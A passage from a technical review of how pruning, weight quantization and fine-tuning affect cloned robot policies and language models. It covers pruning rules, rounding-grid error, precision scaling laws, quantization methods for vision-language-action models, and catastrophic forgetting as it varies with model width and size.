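| Rule for removing weights | LIBERO-Long, no repair | LIBERO-Long, repaired | LIBERO-Plus, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor score for the action loss | 54.4% | 90.0% | 63.4% |
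| Magnitude | 0% | 90.5% | 58.6% |
| Random | 0% | 87.4% | 50.1% |

The original policy scored 65.2% on LIBERO-Plus. After retraining, the policies performed nearly equally well on the tasks used for retraining, but the randomly pruned policy still scored 15 points below the original under changed conditions.

Decisions can also change when accuracy and conditions stay the same. Kim (2026), in *Lottery Tickets Are Not Deployment Tickets*, studied image classifiers that pass their least confident 10% of cases to a human reviewer. Replacing the original network with a pruned and retrained one of similar accuracy changed 7% to 10% of the decisions about which cases to review. Retraining an unpruned network might also change some of these decisions, so pruning may not have caused all of the changes.

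### Starting large or starting small

A large network might be useful even if most of it is later removed, because it contains more possible small networks for pruning to find. Vischer and colleagues tested this by cloning experts with networks of different sizes on a maze and two simple control tasks. They pruned each network with their usual cycle of cuts and retraining. With the same number of weights remaining, policies that started large performed no better than those that started small. The smaller networks could also be pruned to fewer weights before their performance dropped.

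Of these experiments, this one comes closest to a controlled comparison of size, but its pruning rule may have disadvantaged the large networks. Layers with more inputs usually start with smaller weights, so magnitude pruning removes a larger share of their weights.

Some of the weights that pruning removed were spare because the policies had more sensor readings than they needed. Vischer and colleagues found that a simulated walker could reach full performance using only 11 of its 22 inputs.

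Later work suggests that extra weights can hinder reinforcement learning. *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2024 result in which gradual pruning removed 90% to 95% of the weights and improved scores on Atari games, and a 2025 result by Ma and colleagues in which networks pruned at random before training did better than full ones. Pretraining may make the choice of weights less important. *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a random subset of a pretrained language model's weights is reliably enough for one form of reinforcement learning, provided the subset isn't too sparse. Like the experiments by Vischer and colleagues, these results concern learning, so they don't show whether extra weights protect a policy after training.

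Comparisons among VLAs are less controlled. Chen and colleagues' pruned OpenVLA-OFT, with about 2 billion parameters, averaged 97.6% on LIBERO after repair. SmolVLA, which had 2.25 billion parameters from the start, averaged 88.8%. But the pruned policy came from a pretrained 7-billion-parameter model and was also trained with reinforcement learning. A fair test would use the same pretraining data and task training for both policies.

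### Pruning followed by another disturbance

If spare capacity absorbs the damage from pruning, the pruned policy should have less left to absorb the next disturbance. Kim and colleagues' results without repair fit this idea. Removing 27% of OpenVLA-OFT's backbone lowered its success rate by 4 points, going from 27% to 45% lowered it by another 35, and going from 45% to 63% lowered it by another 54. However, they pruned the original policy separately for each level, so no policy was disturbed twice. A success rate can also fall slowly and then suddenly without spare capacity running out, because small errors in the actions may not matter until they make the robot miss an object.

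*Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues, 2025) proves that removing weights from a policy never raises a certain upper limit on the reward it can lose when an adversary alters its observations. The theorem doesn't cover changes to the weights themselves. The limit depends on the product of the sizes of the weight matrices, which deleting weights can't increase, but the policy's actual sensitivity to its observations can rise even as the limit falls. Suppose a policy copies its input to two neurons and combines them with weights of 10 and −9. Deleting the −9 lowers the product from about 19 to 14, but makes the output change ten times as much with the input.

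Two of the VLA studies did apply a second disturbance by rounding the weights of pruned policies. Jabbour and colleagues rounded the original and pruned versions of OpenVLA to 8 bits. Success went from 85.2% to 84.8% in the original and from 31.2% to 31.8% in the pruned version. Both versions used the same model and rounding method, but the rounding was too mild to disturb either. The pruned version also had not been repaired and was already failing most of the time before rounding.

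Chen and colleagues tested a repaired policy with a stronger disturbance by rounding their pruned OpenVLA-OFT to 4 bits, which lowered its success on LIBERO-Long from 94.8% to 91.4%. They did not report the same test on the unpruned OpenVLA-OFT. The unpruned original OpenVLA fell by a similar amount, from 53.7% to 49.8%, but its much lower starting point makes the comparison hard to interpret. Rounding increased the pruned policy's failures by about two-thirds and the unpruned policy's by less than a tenth.

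None of these studies tested whether pruning reduces a policy's protection against later weight changes. To test this, experimenters would compare an original policy with a pruned, retrained one that succeeds equally often and fits the demonstrations equally well. They would add noise to both policies' weights and measure how far each policy's actions and rollouts moved from its own earlier behavior. They would need both absolute and relative noise, because absolute noise disturbs fewer weights in the pruned policy and could make it look more stable.

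## Quantizing cloned policies and language models

Unlike pruning, which sets some weights to zero, quantization moves nearly every weight a short distance. Developers usually train a network with 16 or 32 bits per weight and then round the weights to 8, 4 or even 2 bits to save memory. Larger language models generally lose less performance from this rounding, which supports the case for spare capacity. But the training recipe and the rounding method can matter much more than size, especially below 4 bits.

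### Rounding to a grid

A weight stored in b bits can take 2ᵇ values. The simplest method, round-to-nearest, spaces these values evenly and moves each weight to the closest one. If neighboring values are a step s apart, the error lies between −s/2 and s/2. When the errors spread evenly over that range, their variance is s²/12 and their standard deviation is about 0.29s.

The largest weight usually sets the step, because the grid has to reach it. For a grid from −M to M, where M is the size of the largest weight,

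s = 2M / (2ᵇ − 1)

Removing one bit therefore roughly doubles the step and quadruples the variance of the error.

A single unusually large weight, or outlier, makes the step larger for every weight that shares its grid. Suppose the largest ordinary weight in a group is 0.1 and another is 0.05. The table shows what the 0.05 weight becomes after quantization, with and without an outlier of 1 in the group.

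| Bits | Step without the outlier | 0.05 becomes | Step with the outlier | 0.05 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0008 | 0.0498 | 0.008 | 0.0510 |
| 4 | 0.013 | 0.0467 | 0.13 | 0.0667 |
| 2 | 0.067 | 0.0333 | 0.67 | 0.3333 |

With the outlier and 4 bits, every ordinary weight becomes either 0.067 or −0.067, so it keeps only its sign. With 2 bits, they all become 0.33 or −0.33, more than three times the largest ordinary weight. A grid that includes zero would turn them into zeros instead. Quantization programs limit this damage by giving each small group of weights its own step. A typical group has 128 weights (Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping, 2025, *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*), so an outlier harms only the other 127 in its group.

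Because the quantization step scales with the weights, widening a layer doesn't automatically increase the error in its output. In a layer with n inputs and weights around 1/√n, the rounding errors also shrink in proportion to 1/√n. If these errors are independent, the output error is about the same at every width, as it is with relative noise.

However, rounding errors can be correlated. Suppose a policy splits a steering weight of 1 into 100 copies of 0.01, and an unrelated weight of 0.1 is in the same quantization group. 4-bit quantization rounds every copy down to 0.0067, so the total falls from 1 to 0.67. Random errors of the same size would mostly cancel, leaving a typical error of 0.03 in the total.

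GPTQ, a widely used method, rounds the weights in turn and adjusts the remaining ones to make up for the error so far. In the example, it can round about 75 copies to 0.0067 and 25 to 0.02, which keeps the total close to 1. The adjustment works because a larger weight on one copy can make up for a smaller weight on another. Spare capacity can therefore protect a policy from rounding error, but only if the rounding method uses it.

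Training also helps a network tolerate rounding. *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?* (2026) compares pretrained language models with randomly initialized ones. Rounding changes the weights of both by similar amounts, but the error in the internal signals grows more slowly in the pretrained models. The error each layer adds tends to oppose the error from earlier layers.

### Model size and training data

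In *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024), Kumar, Ankner and colleagues measured how the damage from rounding depends on a language model's size and the amount of training data. They trained models with 30 to 220 million parameters on 1.5 to 26 billion tokens, then rounded the weights with GPTQ. Among models trained on the same amount of data, rounding damaged the larger ones less, but for a given model size, the damage grew with the amount of training data.

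They fitted the rise in loss, δ, with the formula

δ = C · (D^0.51 / N^0.34) · e^(−P/0.59)

where D is the number of training tokens, N is the number of parameters, P is the number of bits per weight after rounding, and C is a constant. The formula explained 97% of the variation in the damage. The trend also appeared with round-to-nearest and with AWQ, a method that takes the network's internal signals into account when it rounds the weights.

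Under this law, doubling the parameters with the data fixed reduces the damage by about 21%, and doubling the data with the size fixed increases it by about 42%. Doubling both increases it by 12%, so a larger model with the same token-parameter ratio should suffer slightly more damage. Removing one bit multiplies the damage by 5.4. Offsetting that through size alone would take roughly 140 times as many parameters, but the experiments covered only a sevenfold range. Kumar and colleagues caution that the constants depend on the architecture and data, and that the trends matter more than the exact values.

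The comparison across sizes holds the data and the rounding method fixed, but larger models also fit the data better. It therefore doesn't show whether they lost less from rounding because they had unused capacity or because of that better fit.

The law also predicts an amount of pretraining data beyond which further training makes the rounded model worse, as overtraining does under random noise. Each additional bit multiplies that amount by 5.4, while doubling the model's size raises it by only 27%. At 8 bits, the amount is unrealistically large. Kumar and colleagues expect the harm to become noticeable at around 5 bits in models trained on far more than 1,000 tokens per parameter.

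Rounding acts more directly like a loss of capacity when developers apply it during training. Kumar and colleagues found that a network trained with fewer bits per weight performs like a full-precision network with fewer parameters. *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining* (2026) similarly combines the limits from parameter count and precision in a single term. A network trained this way can adapt to the rounding, so these laws describe how well it learns, not how stable a finished policy is.

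### The learning-rate challenge

Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues argue that the learning rate, not the amount of data, causes most of the damage that Kumar and colleagues found. They rounded the weights of hundreds of published checkpoints from open language models with up to 32 billion parameters. One of these models, the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3, trained at a constant learning rate for about 10 trillion tokens. The damage from rounding rose early in training, stayed roughly level, and then rose sharply when the developers began lowering the learning rate.

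Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found a similar result in a controlled experiment. They trained a 160-million-parameter model at a constant learning rate and made several finished versions by lowering the rate at different points, after roughly 10 to 100 billion tokens. Rounding the weights did about the same damage to every version.

They then repeated part of Kumar and colleagues' experiment on models with 70 and 160 million parameters. When the learning rate fell gradually throughout training, the damage grew with the amount of data, as in the original. When the rate stayed constant until a short decline at the end, the damage grew more slowly in the smaller model and did not grow in the larger one. Kumar and colleagues had also tested a second schedule, but it used a steady linear decline and they tried it only on their 30-million-parameter model, so they would have missed the effect of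 a long constant phase.

The challenge weakens the claim about data more than the claim about size. With the new schedule, more data still harmed the smaller model but not the larger one. We would expect this if the smaller model were short of capacity, though two model sizes are weak evidence for a trend.

Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues also measured the curvature of the loss, using the trace of the Hessian. The trace stayed steady while the learning rate was constant and rose abruptly when the learning rate fell, and the damage from rounding followed a similar pattern. Models trained at higher peak learning rates reached flatter minima, and rounding did less damage to them even though it moved their weights farther. Two of the models had similar losses before rounding, but the one trained at three times the other's peak rate had the lower loss afterward, so a better fit before rounding doesn't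 explain the difference.

*When Flat Minima Fail* (2026) disputes the role of learning-rate decay. Across 154 checkpoints of Pythia-160m, a language model with about 160 million parameters, the gap between the original and a 4-bit copy grew from 11% to 517% late in training, while the original barely changed. The growth began when the original stopped improving, not when the learning rate began to fall, so the paper attributes it to the updates that continue after a model has converged. A schedule that repeatedly restarted the learning rate at a high value made the gap grow faster than a gradual decline did, so keeping the rate high is not a reliable remedy. The experiments used a single model size.

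Averaging checkpoints is a more promising remedy. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues trained a 160-million-parameter model at a constant learning rate and averaged its recent checkpoints. Before rounding, the averaged model performed worse than versions whose learning rate was lowered at the end of training, but after rounding to 3 bits it outperformed all of them. *Understanding the Weight Averaging Mechanism in LLM Training for Post-Training Quantization* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same advantage after rounding in a 1.3-billion-parameter model, with the largest gain at 2 bits.

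Averaging checkpoints reduces random variation in the weights but also mixes in older, less trained weights. An equal average of ten checkpoints keeps 10% of the variance of independent training noise, and its average age is 4.5 checkpoints. An average that steadily favors more recent checkpoints keeps about 13% of the variance, with an average age of 3. Wang and colleagues found that, in a 125-million-parameter model, the equal average was better at 2 bits and the average favoring recent checkpoints was better at 4 bits.

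Two networks of the same size can therefore differ considerably in how well they withstand rounding. Watts and colleagues likewise reduced the damage from 4-bit rounding by changing only the training method. A fair test of size would have to use the same learning-rate schedule and averaging for every model.

### Robot policies at 4 bits and below

*ActQuant* (Akbari, Akbari and colleagues, 2026) quantizes the vision and language parts of two VLAs, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, and compares GPTQ and AWQ with two methods designed for robot policies. QVLA varies the number of bits by channel. The ActQuant method gives more bits to weight matrices whose outputs are closely related to the expert's actions, then chooses each step to protect the weights that most affect the action loss. The table shows success on the LIBERO robot-arm tasks.

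| Method | OpenVLA-OFT, 4 bits | 3 bits | 2.5 bits | π0.5, 4 bits | 3 bits | 2.5 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTQ | 94.6% | 89.0% | – | 95.7% | 91.3% | – |
| AWQ | 96.1% | 91.5% | – | 96.1% | 93.0% | – |
| QVLA | 96.8% | 37.4% | 0.0% | 95.8% | 92.5% | 79.2% |
| ActQuant | 96.6% | 95.0% | 90.1% | 96.6% | 94.8% | 85.7% |

Before quantization, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 96.9% of the time and π0.5 97.0%. At 4 bits, every method kept success within about 2 percentage points of the original, so neither model size nor quantization method made much difference. At 2 bits, GPTQ, AWQ and QVLA all reduced π0.5's success rate to zero, while ActQuant kept it at 48.0%.

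OpenVLA-OFT is larger than π0.5, with 14.3 gigabytes of weights before rounding compared with 6.7, but it was not consistently more stable. At 2.5 bits, it was 4 points ahead of π0.5 with ActQuant and 79 points behind with QVLA. The policies also differ in design and training, and π0.5 keeps a larger share of its weights at full precision. At a nominal 3 bits with ActQuant, OpenVLA-OFT averaged 3.5 bits over the whole policy and π0.5 averaged 5.6.

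Changing only the quantization method had a much clearer effect. At about 2.6 bits, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 4.5% of the time with round-to-nearest. Choosing each step to favor large weights raised this to 57.7%, and also favoring the weights that most affect the actions raised it to 88.4%. The complete ActQuant method reached 92.1%. The weights took up about 2.7 gigabytes in all these versions.

ActQuant's division of bits also suggests that some parts of a policy have less spare capacity than others. In the language part of π0.5, it gave the key and value matrices an average of 4.5 and 4.2 bits, respectively, while most other matrices got about 2.3. The key and value matrices supply the information that the attention heads combine. Eight heads share each set of keys and values, so these matrices are small but have a wide influence.

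Akbari and colleagues also measured how far two policies rounded to 2.5 bits drifted from the original during 50 rollouts. They compared each action a rounded policy took with the action the original would have taken in the same state, and recorded the typical difference.

| Part of the rollout | ActQuant | Round-to-nearest |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.076 | 0.086 |
| Middle | 0.102 | 0.147 |
| Late | 0.116 | 0.131 |
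| Tasks completed | 38 of 50 | 6 of 50 |

The two policies began with similar errors, but the round-to-nearest policy drifted much farther in the feedback loop. The late figures understate the difference because they include only rollouts that were still running, and most of the round-to-nearest rollouts had already failed. Comparing actions only in the early states would have made the policies look almost equally faithful to the original.

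### Rounding every layer to 2 bits

In *Quantizing in the Loop*, Chen, Chamadol and colleagues (2026) rounded the action part of the policy as well. They tested GR00T N1.7, a VLA with a 1.1-billion-parameter action component, on seven simulated tasks. At full precision it succeeded in 60.4% of 840 episodes. With 2-bit weights, success ranged from 0% with AWQ to 63.8% with their method, LoopQ. Chance could explain LoopQ's gain over full precision, but not its lead over AWQ.

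The best methods store several weights as one code that points to an entry in a table, instead of rounding each weight to an evenly spaced grid. Chen and colleagues compared some of these methods on π0.5, using the standard LIBERO tasks and LIBERO-Plus versions with a changed camera angle or starting position.

| Method | LIBERO, 2 bits | LIBERO-Plus, 2 bits | LIBERO, 1 bit | LIBERO-Plus, 1 bit |
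|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWQ | 51.5% | 15.4% | – | – |
| GPTQ | 70.0% | 39.3% | – | – |
| AQLM (table) | 95.8% | 63.9% | 30.3% | 18.1% |
| QTIP (table) | 97.6% | 72.6% | 65.6% | 39.9% |
| LoopQ (table) | 97.6% | 74.9% | 80.0% | 49.8% |

The original model scored 96.4% on LIBERO and 76.5% on LIBERO-Plus. As with pruning, models with nearly equal scores on familiar tasks can perform differently under changed conditions. At 2 bits, AQLM and LoopQ were within 2 points of each other on LIBERO but 11 points apart on LIBERO-Plus.

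A method's name doesn't fully specify how it was applied. With GPTQ at 2 bits, π0.5 scored 70.0% in Chen and colleagues' comparison but 0% in Akbari and colleagues' tests, even though Chen and colleagues rounded more of the policy. The two studies used different sample data and may have used different group sizes.

Chen and colleagues trace part of the damage to the sample inputs that guide the rounding. GPTQ and similar methods keep each layer's outputs accurate on those inputs, which usually come from demonstrations. This pushes the rounding errors into directions that rarely matter in the demonstrations, such as the weight on the headlight sensor in the earlier example of the daylight-trained policy. Spare capacity provides more of these directions. The policy's actions stay accurate on the demonstrations, but a rollout may reach states where the errors affect them.

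To reduce these errors, Chen and colleagues ran the 2-bit version of GR00T in simulation and took one state from each of 256 rollouts. They added these states to the sample, along with images with altered lighting and cropping, and rounded the original weights again. Errors on rollout states fell in 427 of 432 layers. In the action component, each 1% increase in error on the demonstrations came with a 4.6% reduction in error on the rollout states.

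The new sample raised success on LIBERO-Plus from 55.9% to 57.5%. LoopQ then trains the tables and scales so that the signals reaching the action component match the original's, which raised success to 60.4%, compared with 61.8% for the original. When the rollouts all began from a single starting pose, the policy became better at handling new camera angles but worse at handling new starting positions.

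On a real robot arm, π0.5 completed 59 of 75 trials at full precision and 58 with LoopQ at 2 bits. With two other table methods, QTIP and QuIP#, it completed 49 and 31.

None of these experiments varied the size of a VLA while keeping its training fixed. The closest estimate of a size effect comes from Kumar and colleagues' law for language models, which predicts that rounding does about half as much damage at 220 million parameters as at 30 million. Damage here means a rise in loss, which can't be compared directly with a robot's success rate. Still, at 3 bits and below, the choice of quantization method alone could determine whether a policy stayed nearly intact or failed every task.

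### Changed answers at equal accuracy

Dutta and colleagues found that compressed models flipped many answers between right and wrong while their accuracy stayed nearly the same. They point out that the average loss can hide changes in the same way. If rounding makes some tokens more likely and others less likely by similar amounts on a logarithmic scale, the average loss stays the same. The precision scaling laws could therefore understate how much a model's behavior changes.

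Larger models usually changed fewer answers. Dutta and colleagues tested five rounding methods on the Llama 2 and Yi model families, using MMLU, a broad multiple-choice knowledge test. In nine of the ten comparisons, the largest model in the family changed a smaller share of its right answers than the smallest did. The exception was Yi under SmoothQuant, one of the two 8-bit methods.

Wider margins explain some, but perhaps not all, of this stability. The next table gives the average margin between a model's first and second choices and the range of changes across three 4-bit methods.

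| Llama 2 model | Margin, right answers | Right answers changed | Margin, wrong answers | Wrong answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 0.715 | 8.5–12.8% | 0.493 | 14.9–19.9% |
| 13 billion | 0.720 | 6.0–8.7% | 0.435 | 14.4–16.9% |
| 70 billion | 0.758 | 3.7–5.0% | 0.434 | 9.5–13.2% |

The 7- and 13-billion-parameter models had nearly equal average margins on their right answers, but the larger one changed about a third fewer of them after rounding. The 13- and 70-billion-parameter models had nearly equal average margins on their wrong answers, and again the larger one changed fewer. This suggests that rounding disturbs the outputs of larger models less, even when their margins are similar. However, an average doesn't show how many answers had small margins, and those are the most likely to change.

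*When Quantization Affects Confidence of Large Language Models?* (2024) also links rounding damage in the BLOOM and OPT families to the original model's confidence. Task difficulty matters for the same reason. With one 4-bit method, 8% to 16% of answers flipped on MMLU but only 3% to 6% on PIQA, an easier test of everyday physical reasoning.

Dutta and colleagues don't count a change from one wrong answer to another as a flip. Counting these changes would raise the total on MMLU by 43%. Tasks with longer answers can be less stable, since an early change can affect everything that follows. On multi-step grade-school math problems, 12% to 30% of answers flipped under 8-bit and 4-bit rounding, even though the experimenters tested only large models. In a test of open-ended conversation, compressed models with many flips also gave significantly worse responses than the originals.

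## Fine-tuning and forgetting in small and large models

Unlike rounding, fine-tuning changes a policy's weights in order to change its outputs, so a policy that withstands heavy noise can still lose its old behavior after a little further training. Larger networks forget less in many experiments, but not all. The results depend on how experimenters measure forgetting, how fast they train the networks, and whether the networks they compare have learned the new task equally well.

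### Why fine-tuning can do more harm than noise

A gradient step moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss on the new data fastest, and moving that way changes the outputs quickly. If the old task uses the same features, that direction is probably steep for the old task too. In the earlier example of a network with ten steep directions and nearly a million flat ones, a change along a steep direction raises the loss 100,000 times as much as a random change of the same length does on average. Flatness averaged over all directions therefore doesn't guarantee that the old behavior will survive fine-tuning.

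Mirzadeh, Chaudhry and colleagues (2022), in *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically*, relate the damage to the slopes of the two losses. For a small training step of size η on the new task,

change in old loss ≈ −η · Σᵢ aᵢbᵢ

where aᵢ is the slope of the old loss for weight i and bᵢ is the slope of the new loss. If the two gradients are orthogonal (at right angles), the sum is zero and the old loss stays almost the same. At a minimum of the old loss, every aᵢ is zero, so the first step does damage only through curvature. Once the weights have moved away from the minimum, the slopes matter again.

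### How width could help or hurt

Extra width could make the old and new gradients closer to orthogonal. Suppose a linear policy must change its action by δ in a new state. Gradient descent adds a multiple of that state's vector to the weights, which changes the action in an old state of the same vector length by δ times the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. If the states consist of d independent random features, the cosine is typically about 1/√d in size. The old action then changes by about 10% of δ with 100 features and 1% with 10,000.

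Copies of existing features, which protect a network from relative noise, don't have this effect, because duplicating every feature leaves the angle unchanged.

A wide network may also need to move each weight less, since many small changes add up to the required change in output. In the extreme case, which theorists call lazy training, the weights stay close to their starting values. Suppose a policy feeds two sensors into one hidden neuron, so that its output is

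v · (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂)

with v and w₁ at 1 and w₂ at 0. It responds only to the first sensor. Fine-tuning then teaches it to output 1 when the second sensor reads 1 and the first reads 0. This raises w₂, but it also raises v, which both sensors share. With very small training steps, v² − w₂² stays at 1, so v ends at 1.27. The response to the first sensor has grown by 27%, although that sensor read zero throughout the new training.

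If 100 copies replace the neuron, each with an outgoing weight of 1 and an incoming weight of 0.01 from the first sensor, the same training changes the old response by only 0.005%. If these weights are all 0.1 instead, the change is 27% again. Width helps in this example only if the outgoing weights are collectively large enough that training hardly has to change them.

A policy with no hidden neuron can represent exactly the same behavior, but it would give each sensor its own weight and forget nothing. Mirzadeh and colleagues use a similar pair of linear networks to argue that capacity alone can't explain forgetting, because forgetting also depends on how gradient descent moves the weights.

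Spare capacity could also do harm. Suppose 100 new demonstrations follow the old steering rule, but the driver's hand adds a random error of about 0.1 to each. A policy with a single weight can only average these errors, so with sensor readings around 1, its weight shifts by about 0.01. A policy with enough weights can fit every demonstration exactly, including the errors. Its action then drifts by about 0.1 in an old state that closely resembles one of the new ones.

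### Width experiments with image classifiers

Mirzadeh and colleagues trained networks of different widths on one task after another, without showing them the earlier tasks again. A fully connected network learned to read handwritten digits at five rotations. A convolutional network, WideResNet-10, learned 20 tasks, each with five kinds of object. The table gives the accuracy on each task just after the network learned it, and the average drop from a task's best accuracy to its final accuracy.

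| Network | Width | Accuracy just after learning | Average forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 32 | 95.5% | 36.9 points |
| Fully connected | 128 | 96.0% | 31.5 points |
| Fully connected | 512 | 96.4% | 29.6 points |
| Fully connected | 2,048 | 96.6% | 26.7 points |
| WideResNet-10 | standard | 81.1% | 37.3 points |
| WideResNet-10 | 2 times | 82.9% | 34.9 points |
| WideResNet-10 | 4 times | 83.9% | 33.8 points |
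| WideResNet-10 | 8 times | 87.5% | 29.4 points |

The wider networks learned the tasks at least as well as the narrower ones and forgot less, so weaker learning doesn't explain the difference. On the digits, widening the network helped about as much as letting the narrowest one keep 125 to 250 old examples for review. Adding layers didn't reduce forgetting and sometimes increased it.

The tasks and the number of passes through the data were the same at every width, but Mirzadeh and colleagues chose the best training settings for each network separately. Some of the benefit could therefore come from different learning rates.

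They also found that the gradients of different tasks were closer to orthogonal in wider networks. This is weak evidence for the first explanation, because even random directions become more nearly orthogonal as the number of weights grows. The angle could approach 90 degrees even if the extra weights did not protect the old task.

In *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020), Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu had found that forgetting depended little on network size. They mostly trained standard image classifiers on two tasks in a row, whereas Mirzadeh and colleagues used five or 20 tasks and started from a very narrow network. Small differences in forgetting can build up over a long sequence of tasks, and extra width may matter less in a network that is already wide.

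Guha and Lakshman supported the second of these explanations in *On the Diminishing Returns of Width for Continual Learning* (2024). They proved that widening a class of feed-forward networks reduces forgetting by less and less, and observed the same pattern in networks wider than those in earlier studies. Mirzadeh and colleagues' digit results are roughly consistent with this. The first fourfold increase in width reduced forgetting by 5.4 points, and the next two by 1.9 and 2.9.

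### Three answers for language models

*Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (Bethune, Grangier and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that larger language models forget less. The team pretrained five models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters, using about 100 tokens per parameter, and fine-tuned them on 12 kinds of text, including emails and computer code. In each run, they selected the checkpoint that did best on unseen text of the new kind and measured how much its pretraining loss had risen. When the new text consisted of scientific papers, small models lost up to 80% of the progress they had made in pretraining.

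They fitted the rise in pretraining loss with the formula

rise = A · D^β / ((1 + Bp) · N)^α + E

where D is the number of different fine-tuning tokens, N is the number of parameters and p is the share of pretraining text mixed into the new data. The other constants depend on the kind of text. The exponent α ranged from 0.32 to 0.81, so doubling a model's size reduced the first term by between 20% and 43%.

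With the constants for scientific papers, the formula predicts that fine-tuning on 30 million tokens raises the loss by about 0.7 in the smallest model and 0.1 in the largest. Mixing in 1% pretraining text has the same effect in the formula as making the model 6.4 times as large.

The models in this comparison had roughly the same number of pretraining tokens per parameter, but their learning rates differed. Bethune and colleagues fine-tuned each model at one-thirtieth of its peak pretraining rate, which was less than a third as high for the two largest models as for the three smaller ones. The lower rate probably doesn't explain the whole trend. When they fitted the formula only to the three smaller models, which shared a rate, it predicted the pretraining loss of the two larger ones to within 0.83%. But if that loss was around 3, the error was about 0.025, which is not negligible compared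 with a rise of 0.1.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found no such improvement with size. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on chemistry questions, using many combinations of learning rate, batch size and training length. For each model, they plotted accuracy on chemistry against accuracy on older skills, such as general knowledge and programming, and kept the best tradeoffs. The larger models started with better general abilities, but at every size, high accuracy on chemistry came with a substantial loss of older skills.

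In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned seven models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 4 to 80 billion parameters, on legal or medical text. They measured changes in knowledge, reasoning, style and many other abilities, and found that forgetting did not depend consistently on model size. One 80-billion-parameter model kept its scores for knowledge and instruction following after legal training, but its multilingual score fell by 16.4%.

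Some individual abilities did show an effect of size, usually with larger losses in smaller models. Small and medium models lost the most in mathematics, completeness of answers and keeping to a required output format. Smaller models also lost more of their ability to cite sources correctly. The effect of size was hard to isolate, however, because there were only two or three models from each family. The 80-billion-parameter model also uses only a small part of its network for each token, so its total size may overstate the capacity available at any one time.

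### What could reconcile the results

Whether small or large models forget more can depend on the metric. Suppose fine-tuning lowers a small model's score on an old test from 50% to 40%, and a large model's from 80% to 68%. The large model has lost more points (12 compared with 10), but a smaller share of its original score (15% compared with 20%). Similarly, in Bethune and colleagues' results, small models lost a larger share of their pretraining progress, but replacing what the large models lost would take many more hours of computation.

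The learning rate matters because the same rate can change models of different sizes by different amounts. Thede and colleagues used one rate for all seven models in instruction training. Shenfeld and colleagues tried several rates for each model and compared the best tradeoffs, which is a fairer test of whether size makes forgetting avoidable. However, a developer can't use that comparison to tell which model would forget less under one standard recipe.

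Comparisons between model sizes also need to account for how much each model has learned. After the same number of training steps, a large model might have forgotten more only because it has learned more of the new task. Shenfeld and colleagues' plots allow comparisons at equal accuracy on the new task. Bethune and colleagues compared each model at its own best point and found that the larger models had learned the new text better and forgotten less. Thede and colleagues did not match new-task performance across sizes.

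The range of model sizes may explain some of the remaining disagreement. If Bethune and colleagues' formula for scientific papers held for much larger models, 30 million tokens of fine-tuning would raise the loss by about 0.09 at 3 billion parameters and 0.07 at 14 billion. Most of that rise comes from the constant E, which doesn't shrink as models grow. Bethune and colleagues attribute E to the start of fine-tuning, when the learning rate goes back up and undoes part of the benefit of lowering it at the end of pretraining. The formula would therefore predict a small effect of model size over the range that Shenfeld and colleagues tested, although it predicts loss, not test scores.

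The training method can affect forgetting as much as model size does. Overtraining, the choice of optimizer and sharpness-aware pretraining all changed how much networks of a fixed size forgot, and evolution strategies caused less forgetting than a genetic algorithm.

Thede and colleagues also kept the model's size fixed and varied how freely fine-tuning could change it. They used LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights alone and trains a compact correction to each weight matrix. The rank of the correction limits how many independent patterns it can contain. Higher ranks improved performance on legal tasks but increased forgetting, so giving the update more freedom did not remove the tradeoff between learning and forgetting.

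### How far the outputs move

If wide networks forget less because their weights move less, the size of the weight change should predict forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this in a small network that had learned to sort clothing images and to tell even digits from odd ones. They then trained it on the digits alone. For an image of an even digit, any even digit counted as correct, so the network could learn the task in many ways.

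The change in the network's output probabilities on the digits was the best predictor of forgetting on the clothing. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and fine-tuned outputs explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while the total change in the weights explained 34%. In the language models, the divergence explained 71%. Small weight changes therefore don't guarantee stable behavior.

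The training labels also affected how much the network forgot. Ordinary fine-tuning used an arbitrary set of correct labels and caused considerable forgetting. Reinforcement learning caused less, because it rewarded correct answers that the network already tended to give. When Shenfeld and colleagues chose the correct labels closest to the network's original outputs, supervised training caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. By the same reasoning, a cloned policy should forget more when it learns from a new expert whose behavior differs greatly from its own, even if both approaches work.

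### Robot policies that learn one task after another

*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) compares large and small cloned policies on the LIBERO robot-arm tasks. The large ones were π0 and GR00T N1.5, two VLAs with about 3 billion parameters each. The small ones had 15 to 26 million parameters and learned to control the robot from scratch. Each policy learned four groups of ten tasks, one task at a time within a group.

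The experimenters used experience replay, which mixes stored examples from earlier tasks into the training data for the new one. Pomerleau's buffer of older road images served the same purpose in 1990. They measured forgetting as the average drop in a policy's success rate on a task, from just after it learned the task to after each later one. A score of 0.2 means success fell by 20 percentage points on average, and a negative score means it rose. The table shows the scores averaged over the four groups for three amounts of replay.

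| Policy | Parameters | Success when first learned (20% replay) | Forgetting, 20% replay | 2% replay | 0.2% replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 3 billion | 76.8% | −0.016 | 0.145 | 0.570 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 3 billion | 91.9% | 0.027 | 0.269 | 0.752 |
| BC-Diffusion Policy | 26 million | 69.6% | 0.127 | 0.537 | 0.720 |
| BC-Transformer | 15 million | 58.5% | 0.245 | 0.443 | 0.617 |
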